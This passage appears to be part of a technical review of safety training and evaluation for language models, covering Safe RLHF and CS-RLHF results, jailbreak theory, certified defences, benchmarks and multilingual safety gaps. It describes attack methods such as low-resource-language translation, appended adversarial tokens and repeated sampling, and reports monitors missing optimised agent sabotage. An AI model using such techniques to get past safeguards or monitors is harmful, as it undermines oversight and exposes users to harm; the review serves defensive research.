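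A second test used 1,000 held-out prompts and added review by human experts. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe. CS-RLHF's cost model classified 786 of the same responses as safe, and the experts agreed on 714 of those. Safe RLHF's cost model had therefore classified as unsafe at least 620 responses that the experts considered safe.

The test is less informative about which policy was safer, because the published counts include the experts' verdicts only on responses that one of the cost models had passed. The Safe RLHF policy could have given from 714 to 928 safe responses and the CS-RLHF policy from 842 to 944, so the ranges overlap.

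The two policies performed similarly on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF policy handled 400 of the 450 prompts correctly and the CS-RLHF policy 416.

### Why the two cost models disagree

The figure of 94 safe responses in 1,000 is hard to reconcile with other measurements. In the RePO experiments, the cost model rated 90.6% of a Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, though the prompts were different. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports testing Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF data. The model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues' lowest accuracy figure was 84.54%. The way the scores were converted might explain part of this. The published examples give Safe RLHF costs such as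 0.70 and 0.80 for harmless refusals. If these are signed scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a misplaced cut-off could produce this many false alarms.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead attributes the problem to the loss function used to train Safe RLHF's cost model. K responses to one prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels. The comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero just because another response is safer. In the paper's example, the safest response scores −0.9, and five responses are enough to push another safe response to +0.1.

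This argument seems to rest on a misreading of the loss. Dai and colleagues average the label term over pairs, so every comparison includes a label for each of its two responses. With one label term per comparison, the best score for the second response in the example is −0.45, which is below zero and so still counts as safe. The example therefore does not explain the false alarms, though they may be real.

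### What the CS-RLHF certificate covers

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If all rewards lie between −R and R, and λ ≥ R/ε, then the policy that maximises the objective exceeds the limit d by at most ε on average.

The constant appears to be too small by a factor of two. The best policy must score at least as well on the objective as any policy that meets the limit, so

λ · (excess over the limit) ≤ (reward of the best policy) − (reward of the compliant policy) ≤ 2R

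and the excess can be as large as 2R/λ. The published proof arrives at R/λ by treating the compliant policy's average reward as if it could not be negative.

For example, let R = 1, d = 0 and λ = 10, so that the excess should be at most 0.1 according to the theorem. Suppose the model can give only two responses, one with a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15. The objective is −1 for the first and 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5 for the second, so the best policy always gives the second response and exceeds the limit by 0.15. The theorem becomes correct if it requires λ ≥ 2R/ε.

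The repaired bound is still loose in practice. The team trained with λ = 20, so if rewards ran from −10 to 10, the bound would allow an excess of 1, which is the entire range of the cost. The bound also limits only the average modelled cost under P, and only if the policy maximises the objective exactly.

The paper lists its cost thresholds as −0.4 and −0.5, although the cost cannot fall below zero. If these values are correct, the penalty never switches off, and CS-RLHF amounts to subtracting 20 times the cost from the reward. If the minus signs are a mistake, a policy could meet limits of 0.4 and 0.5 with 40% or more of its responses unsafe. In either case, the low harm rates in the tests don't follow from the limit.

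### Other datasets and other judges

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also used the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF policy responded unsafely to 86 prompts and the CS-RLHF policy to 17. The Safe RLHF policy failed on 12 of 20 prompts about malware and hacking, compared with 2 for CS-RLHF, while both failed on 2 of 20 about economic harm. The team had written 200 similar prompts of its own, so JailbreakBench was not entirely new to CS-RLHF.

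The following table puts these results for Safe RLHF beside the GPT-4 figure from the RePO evaluation, which tested a released policy.

| Test prompts | Judge | Safe RLHF responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' test set | crowdworkers | 2.45% |
| 200 harmful prompts from XSTest | human judges | 10.5% |
| Random prompts from CS-RLHF's collection | human judges | 36.0% |
| JailbreakBench | human judges | 43.0% |
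| RePO's test, mostly other safety datasets | GPT-4 | 48.8% |
| 120 prompts labelled as jailbreaks | CS-RLHF's cost model | 81.7% |

The XSTest figure counts harmful prompts that the policy failed to refuse correctly. The same team produced the JailbreakBench figure, also using human judgement, but the two figures differ by a factor of four. The choice of prompts can evidently matter as much as the choice of training method.

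SACPO, from 2024, and its variant P-SACPO are among several constrained methods that build on DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Human judges compared both with CS-RLHF on 1,172 of CS-RLHF's own held-out prompts. They found CS-RLHF's response more harmless than SACPO's in 554 cases and less harmless in 509, a difference small enough to be chance. Against P-SACPO the counts were 127 and 97, with 948 ties. CS-RLHF had a clearer lead over Safe RLHF, at 677 to 455. SACPO and P-SACPO are both older than CS-RLHF's jailbreak data, but they were nearly as harmless as CS-RLHF on prompts from its own collection.

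Zhang and colleagues used two datasets, but they trained separate policies on each and did not test any policy on prompts from the other dataset. They required the policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to improve the average safety score by a set amount, from 3 to 9 points, and the improvements on held-out prompts from that dataset came close to these targets. The policies trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF had to meet requirements for both harmlessness and humour, and they generally did so on 2,000 prompts from that dataset. The method therefore works on more than one dataset. Du and colleagues also used a second dataset, TruthfulQA, but it is about false statements, so it can't show how well a limit on harmful responses carries over to new prompts.

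*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a comparison by another group, which trained its own Safe RLHF policies from newer 3-billion-parameter models. With Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the alternatives, which included two DPO-based methods (one of them SafeDPO) and several methods that steer the model during generation. All 1,024 test prompts came from the BeaverTails test set, and BeaverTails had also supplied the data for the reward and cost models, so the test distribution Q was close to the training distribution P.

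The group used two judges: Dai and colleagues' released reward and cost models, and GPT-4o mini. Across methods, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for the released models. The group concludes that GPT-4o mini tends to merge the two into one impression of quality. It could therefore rate a policy as safer partly because the policy writes better answers. The released models rate the two more separately, but they were trained on data much like the policies' own training data, so they could miss the same problems the policies do.

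The group's own method, LARA, sets λ using a small sample of prompts, and the paper warns that this value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the sample. It suggests resampling the prompts many times, recalculating λ each time and using one of the higher values. This allows for chance variation in the sample, but not for types of prompt the sample never contained.

### When new dangers appear

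All these tests changed the prompts but kept the same definition of harm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) instead changes what counts as dangerous. Its agent moves through a grid of 25 rooms, described to it in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". It has to get from one corner to the opposite one without entering a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second danger zone appears.

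The agent learns the constraint from examples of safe and unsafe routes. In the basic version, the constraint is a table with an estimated risk for each action in each room. A second version fine-tunes DistilBERT, a small language model. Chua and colleagues compared both versions with agents that had no constraint and with agents whose constraint the researchers wrote by hand and updated after the change. A run succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger zone.

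| Agent | Constraint | Violations per run, before | Violations per run, after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | none | 1.76 | 2.59 | 19% |
| Table | learned | 0.83 | 1.52 | 23% |
| Table | hand-written | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% |
| DistilBERT | none | 1.34 | 2.18 | 29% |
| DistilBERT | learned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| DistilBERT | hand-written | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% |

The learned constraint reduced violations both before and after the change. But Chua and colleagues continued training after the second danger zone appeared, using new examples that took it into account. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent adapts with new data, not whether an old constraint holds in a new situation. Without the new examples, the old constraint could not have held, because the table stores each room's risk separately.

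The DistilBERT agent with the learned constraint had zero violations but succeeded only 20% of the time, while the one with the hand-written constraint succeeded 90% of the time with almost no violations. The low success rate makes the zero violations less impressive, because an agent can avoid every danger zone by staying near its starting point, much as a chat model can avoid harm by refusing everything. A harm rate on new prompts should therefore be reported with a measure of helpfulness on the same prompts.

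### Separating the constraint from the prompts

A fall in harm on new prompts could come from the constraint or from more and better training prompts, and the three Beaver rounds can't separate these two effects. Between the first and second rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the prompts, the cost limit, the preference data, the reward and cost models, and the learning rate for λ, which rose from 0.01 to 0.04.

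For a better comparison, the Safe RLHF paper replaced λ, which is adjusted during training, with a fixed weight ν. Training then maximised R − νC, where R scores helpfulness and C scores harm. The paper tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100 and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Since only the weighting was meant to differ, this is evidence that adjusting λ during training helps. It is weaker evidence about the constraint as a whole, because the fixed-weight policies were also penalised for harm.

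In another experiment, the researchers applied ordinary RLHF to responses from the first round, with a single preference label for each pair. Harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The prompts were the same, but both the labels and the objective differed.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes an experiment that swaps the cost model and the objective one at a time. Human judges rated these shares of responses safe:

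| Cost model | Objective | CS-RLHF's collection | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier from outside the project, ranked the four policies in the same order on JailbreakBench, rating 53.0%, 63.5%, 68.0% and 93.5% of their responses safe.

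With Safe RLHF's cost model, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench by 10.5 points. That is only slightly more than the margin of error for a difference between two sets of 200 responses, which is about 9 points before allowing for variation between training runs. The gain with CS-RLHF's cost model was more convincing, at 20.5 points.

This gain may still have come from the fixed penalty being stronger, rather than from the form of the objective. When the team let λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, its cost model rated every response safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply. The effect of swapping the cost model comes largely from the training data. CS-RLHF's cost model was trained on labelled jailbreak attempts, and the policy learned from its scores.

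*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* best isolates the penalty's effect, because when LARA picks among several complete responses, only λ varies, while the language model, prompts and scoring models stay the same. As λ rose, the average cost fell and met the limit at about the calculated λ. In the Llama experiment, the released cost model also rated the chosen responses much less harmful at the calculated λ of 0.6 than at zero. But GPT-4o mini's ratings barely changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2, so the two models' ratings conflict on whether the penalty made much difference, even on prompts close to training.

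To measure how much a constraint adds outside P, a developer could train policies with and without the constraint, each with and without red-team prompts. The developer would then test all four policies on prompts from a source not used to train them or the cost model. None of the comparisons above has this design.

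## Adversarial prompts

The tests and bounds so far treat Q as fixed in advance. An attacker picks prompts after seeing how the policy responds, so Q depends on the policy and concentrates on its weak points. If h(x) is again the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, and the attacker can choose any Q at all, the highest possible harm rate is

max over Q of Σ Q(x)h(x) = max over x of h(x)

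because the attacker does best by sending only the prompt with the highest h(x). Training limits an average over P, and a very low average is compatible with a maximum of 1.

### One prompt in a million

Suppose a policy always responds harmfully to one prompt, which makes up a millionth of P, and never to any other. If harmless responses have a cost of −3 and harmful ones +5, this prompt raises the average cost from −3 to −2.999992, so the Lagrange multiplier in Safe RLHF would hardly change. A held-out test of 15,000 prompts has a 98.5% chance of not including the prompt. But an attacker who finds it gets a harmful response every time and can share the prompt with others.

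The density-ratio bound from the section on changes in the mix of prompts allows for this. The prompt is a million times as common under the attacker's Q as under P, so the bound multiplies a harm rate of one in a million by a million, which gives 100%.

A low average does slow down an attacker who guesses. Someone drawing prompts at random from P would need about 693,000 tries for an even chance of hitting this one. Real attackers start from the request they want answered, use the model's responses to decide what to try next, and copy prompts that have worked for others. Simple persistence also helps. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

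1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 tries.

### A theorem about small probabilities of harm

Training can make harmful responses rarer without eliminating them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring the harmful behaviour back.

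They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question, such as politeness. They then treat the language model M, before anyone has prompted it, as a mixture of two sources of text:

M = α · M₋ + (1 − α) · M₊

M₋ is the badly behaved component, M₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component, which may be tiny but not zero. Two further assumptions do most of the work:

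- Whatever the prompt, the expected score of M₋'s next sentence is at most γ, a number below zero.
- The two components stay distinguishable. If M₋ writes a text, each new sentence is on average more probable under M₋ than under M₊, and the average logarithm of this ratio is always greater than some β > 0.

The theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

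(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

The proof works like Bayesian updating. Given a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like M₋ rather than M₊ are

[α / (1 − α)] · [M₋(s) / M₊(s)]

The attacker can change the second factor by choosing the prompt, while the first is fixed once training ends. If the prompt is sampled from M₋, the logarithm of the second factor grows by more than β per sentence on average. At least one prompt of n sentences must match or exceed that average, so for that prompt the second factor is more than e^(βn). Even if α is very small, the bad component dominates once βn is well above ln(1/α).

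Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, training that only lowers the probability of harm adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. With α = 10⁻⁹, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.9 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller raises this only to 6.3.

Wolf and colleagues also find that some common precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't rule the attack out. Choosing the best-behaved of n sampled responses adds ln(n)/β sentences. If a fixed opening prompt tells the model to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that opening. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text in total because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the context and shifts the odds back towards M₊.

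### How well the assumptions fit

Writing a model as a mixture of two components assumes very little, since any model can be written that way in many ways. The stronger assumption is that a component with a fixed weight α keeps behaving badly after every prompt, however long.

If a model gives a harmful response with probability 1% whatever the prompt, harm has a positive probability but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because its probability of producing n harmful sentences in a row shrinks like 0.01ⁿ, so it can't contain a persistently bad component with a fixed weight. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability "within the limits of this framework", and this model falls outside those limits.

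Real language models adapt to their context, so they are more like the mixture than the counterexample. Wolf and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained with RLHF. They couldn't extract a true bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to express a bad behaviour and fed the copy's sentences to the original. For disagreeableness, the original moved towards the copy's behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to what their fitted values of α and β predicted. A fixed opening prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20.

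They also found that β was about five times as large after RLHF as before. They conjecture that training generally makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, and that the second effect could cancel the first.

The evidence comes from one family of older models and from behaviours such as expressing disagreeable or anti-immigration views, which are rather different from giving usable instructions for a crime. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so a response that starts badly and then turns into a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. I don't think the theorem proves that every imperfect model can be jailbroken.

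### Defences with a certificate

Certified defences offer a worst-case guarantee, but only against a limited set of changes to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest, erase-and-check, which places a filter in front of the language model. It erases up to d tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs the filter on the original and on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

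If an attacker adds up to d tokens to disguise a harmful request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure blocks the prompt. This holds for any added tokens, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

The certificate holds for the worst of the additions it covers, but its rate is still an average over requests. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, so the certified rate for those requests with additions is also 92%. An attacker can still use one of the other 8% or reword a request. A smaller filter that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose recognised all 120 test requests, which by the zero-failure formula allows a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests. Its training data came from AdvBench too, so it could do worse on requests from a different collection.

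The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they all come at the end, the procedure needs only d extra checks, and with d = 20 the Llama 2 version still let through 97% of harmless prompts. If they can be anywhere, the procedure needs far more checks, since there are about 768,000 ways to erase up to six tokens from a prompt of 30. In this setting, the smaller filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions is much faster and caught over 90% of attacks in a test with additions at the end, but it provides no certificate.

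Another family of defences relies on the fragility of many attack prompts. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it did not hold. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was about

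0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The attack success rate drops below 5% at six changes to the prompt but never below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker certificate, which allows for an attack surviving k or more changes with probability up to ε. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten altered copies of the prompt are typically enough to stop at least 95% of attacks. But k and ε come from measurements on known attacks, so the guarantee covers only attacks that are equally fragile. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

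Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs the altered copies, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model sees them. Their guarantee applies to voting defences in general. With N copies, the vote ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

refusal rate per copy ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

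For ε = 0.05, the model has to refuse at least 89% of the copies on average when N is 10, and 62% when N is 100. Only testing can show whether it does so for a new attack. If the model refuses only 40% of the copies, voting makes refusal less likely, since a vote over 101 copies would end in refusal only about 2% of the time.

Lin and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the amount of alteration. They call the constant of proportionality a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition only limits how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum rise.

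### A certificate with an error

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much stronger certificates. Their defence hides a random selection of the tokens in the user's prompt, has a specially trained model decide from the rest whether to refuse, and takes a majority vote over many selections. If the attacker replaces r of the N tokens and each selection keeps k, the probability that a selection contains none of the replaced tokens is

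ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The attacker can change the model's decision only in the other selections, a share of 1 − ρ. Each changed vote moves from one side to the other, so the result is safe if the winning margin is greater than 2(1 − ρ).

The proof reaches this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by exactly 1. The difference is decisive because, if each selection keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the selections. An attacker whose token changes the decision wherever it appears would win the vote, so no certificate is possible even for one replacement, yet the paper reports a median of eight replacements.

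Since a margin can't exceed 1, the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half. This gives an upper limit on the number of replacements that the method can certify:

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median of certified replacements | Most that the proof allows | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
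| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Any real certificate from this method therefore comes with a large loss of usefulness. The defence may still work well in practice. When Cheng and colleagues kept 70% of tokens, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result is for a known attack.

### Red-teaming and filters outside the model

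A developer can add attack prompts to training instead of restricting the attacker, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. This moves P towards the attackers' distribution. If known attacks make up 10% of P and the harm rate under P is at most 0.1%, the harm rate on those attacks is at most 1%, even if they cause all the harm. If P contains no attacks, the 0.1% limit doesn't bound the harm rate on them. CS-RLHF's results on held-out jailbreak prompts are consistent with a benefit from adding attacks to training.

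Attackers can choose their prompts after training ends. Training on one round of attacks produces a new policy with weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet. The team can look for them in another round, but whether it finds any depends on how hard it tries. If 3,000 independent tries all fail, the success rate per try could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker using the same methods would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, and an attacker with better methods could succeed sooner.

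A separate filter on prompts or responses gives the attacker a second obstacle, which the theorem of Wolf and colleagues doesn't cover. If the policy and the filter each fail on 1% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. But an attacker looks for prompts on which both fail, so multiplying the two rates can greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed.

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. In work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of an AI agent's harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% after the researchers optimised the attacks (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). The tests covered sabotage by an agent, not prompts from users, so the figures don't carry over to chat filters.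 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which measures how current models respond to known attacks. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. Each model received the requests in plain form and in versions altered by the attacks. The published figures are based on results from 11 attacks.

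Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the hazards that models handled best without an attack:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

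Without an attack, harm rates for the 11 hazards ranged from about 2% to 20%. Under attack, they were all between 14% and 23%. A low harm rate on plain requests was therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack. The 1.56% rate without an attack reflects only three unsafe responses out of 192, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

Differences between models were larger still. For the three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, the share of unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The overall rise was 7.57 points, so the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The comparison by size is tentative because it covers only eight models, and one of the smaller models helped generate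 one of the attacks, which may have made that model look more vulnerable.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the three surprising results. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. The automatic judge may have missed harm in unusual responses. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known attack, whether or not the underlying request is harmful. Such refusals would offer little protection against an attack in a new style. The benchmark can't yet distinguish these explanations, though a future version may separately test for refusals triggered by a prompt's style and by its content.

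The headline rates also depend on how the requests and attacks were chosen. The team chose requests to which at least two of 12 models had responded unsafely in earlier tests and most had responded safely, so even the 11.08% rate does not describe a random sample of harmful requests. The attacks were fixed in advance and limited to a single message, whereas a determined attacker would try several attacks. If 11 attacks each succeeded independently 18.65% of the time, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. The same requests probably resist many attacks, which would lower that figure, but an average over attacks doesn't show by how much.

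The judge's published error rates cannot be used to correct the headline figures. On responses that people had labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. Either the labelled responses, which came from just 15 requests, were harder to judge than most of the benchmark, or the published rates mean something other than their description.

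### Judges and numbers of tries

Nguyen and colleagues studied how such choices affect measured success rates. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. The first method counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third used a language model, Qwen3-30B, with detailed instructions to check whether the response was specific and convincing.

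An attack that translated the requests into other languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first method, 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which avoids the refusal phrases but doesn't help with the request. On another attack, the third method was less strict than the classifier, counting 37.3% of the results as successes when the classifier counted none. Without human labels, we can't tell from these disagreements which method was right in each case.

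The number of tries also mattered. On one model, an attack that could use up to 25 responses per request led a single-response attack by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks five responses, which also meant simplifying the first attack's search, the first attack trailed by 50 points.

They also sent Llama 2 7B the 50 requests without any attack. With one response per request, none of the three methods classified any response as a success. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the language-model judge classified at least one response as a success for 50% of the requests, and the refusal-phrase method did so for all of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so the true share may be lower than 50%, but the increase with repeated sampling matches Angell and colleagues' results.

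Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. To measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, a developer therefore has to check the judge against human labels on the responses the search selects, because its error rate on randomly chosen responses can be much lower.

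## Other languages

Someone who writes in Yoruba or Telugu may send prompts that a policy handles badly without searching for them as an attacker would, because training included few or no prompts in that language. If P contains only English prompts, the density ratio for prompts in any other language is infinite, so the policy can meet the constraint under P however it responds to them. If the policy also refuses harmful requests in those languages, it does so because of how the network represents meaning.

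Safety training in one language may plausibly transfer in part to others. A model that has learned from text in many languages may represent a request and its translation in similar ways, so training that changes its response to one would also change its response to the other. The amount of transfer depends on the language and the type of harm.

### Transfer from English-only training

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text. They used DPO on 24,576 English examples, each pairing a toxic continuation of a prompt with a non-toxic one. They tested the models on prompts in 17 languages from RTP-LX, a collection of text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, an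 automatic toxicity classifier.

For mGPT, the smallest model, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the 17 languages. For the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share started between 49.2% and 64.2% and ended between 14.5% and 23.2%. Li and colleagues think the reduction was smaller for the larger models because they adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters.

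Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. Some layers of a language model work like a large set of detectors. Each detector has a key vector, which determines what text activates it, and a value vector, which determines which next words it makes more likely. The researchers found that the same key vectors respond to toxic prompts in various languages and that the matching value vectors promote toxic words in several languages. Training in English suppressed these activations, so it had an effect in many languages.

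Transfer to Hindi, Korean and Czech was weakest in mGPT. Li and colleagues suggest that mGPT saw less text in these languages and aligned them less closely with English. They measured alignment with bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model's internal representations can be used to match a sentence to its translation. Accuracy on this task correlated strongly with transfer. Although this test doesn't measure how often a model produces harmful output, a developer can run it without harmful prompts or a judge of harm, so it's an easy way to decide which languages to check first.

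These results are only indirect evidence about a constraint on harmful responses, because DPO sets no limit on harm and continuing a hateful sentence differs from responding to a request for dangerous instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found little transfer between languages, even from English to Chinese, when the task was to refuse malicious instructions. One possible reason is that a model can avoid toxic text largely by avoiding certain words, but refusing a request depends on identifying what the user wants to do.

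### The first multilingual tests

In 2023, translation alone was an effective attack. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests from AdvBench with Google Translate into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share of requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% in English to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). For high-resource languages, it stayed below 15%, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

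Two studies from 2024 covered more ordinary use. Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to lead to harmful content, even when the user wasn't attacking the model. Wang and colleagues tested four models on XSafety, a benchmark they built with 14 safety categories in 10 languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) reports that all four gave significantly more unsafe responses in languages other than English.

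### How large the gap is in newer tests

The most careful human judgements come from a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts per language, of which 251 were attempts to override the model's instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and some were harmless. Where the human annotators disagreed with the automatic judge, the annotators' verdict counted.

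The two models tested, anonymised as A and B, gave acceptable responses 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Every language scored within about 10–15% of English. Jailbreak protection was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for model A and about 14% below for model B. In Cantonese, which the institutes tested only on privacy and intellectual property, a prompt was as likely to get an unacceptable response only in English as only in Cantonese.

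The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described the exercise in February 2025, so the results are older than the 2026 paper suggests. Most of the results come from a single run per language.

Newer figures for individual languages come from Anthropic, which runs the same harmful requests in seven languages before each release. The table combines figures from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The first three columns of figures give the share of clearly harmful requests that did not get a harmless response, as graded by Anthropic. The last column gives the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused.

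| Language | Sonnet 4.5, harm | Opus 4.6, harm | Mythos Preview, harm | Opus 4.6, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 2.36% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 2.10% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin | 2.66% | 0.36% | 2.47% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 2.22% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 1.99% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 2.03% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.94% | 1.06% |

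Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the three, showed the usual pattern, with about twice as much harm in Korean as in English. Opus 4.6 showed more harm in English than in Korean. Mythos Preview showed hardly any difference between languages, but Anthropic had changed the test by then, so its results aren't comparable with those of the other two.

Opus 4.6 did best on harmful requests in Arabic and Hindi, but it also refused harmless requests most often in those languages (last column), which makes the reversal less reassuring. It may be more cautious in them without being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Russian doesn't fit this explanation, since both rates were lower than in English.

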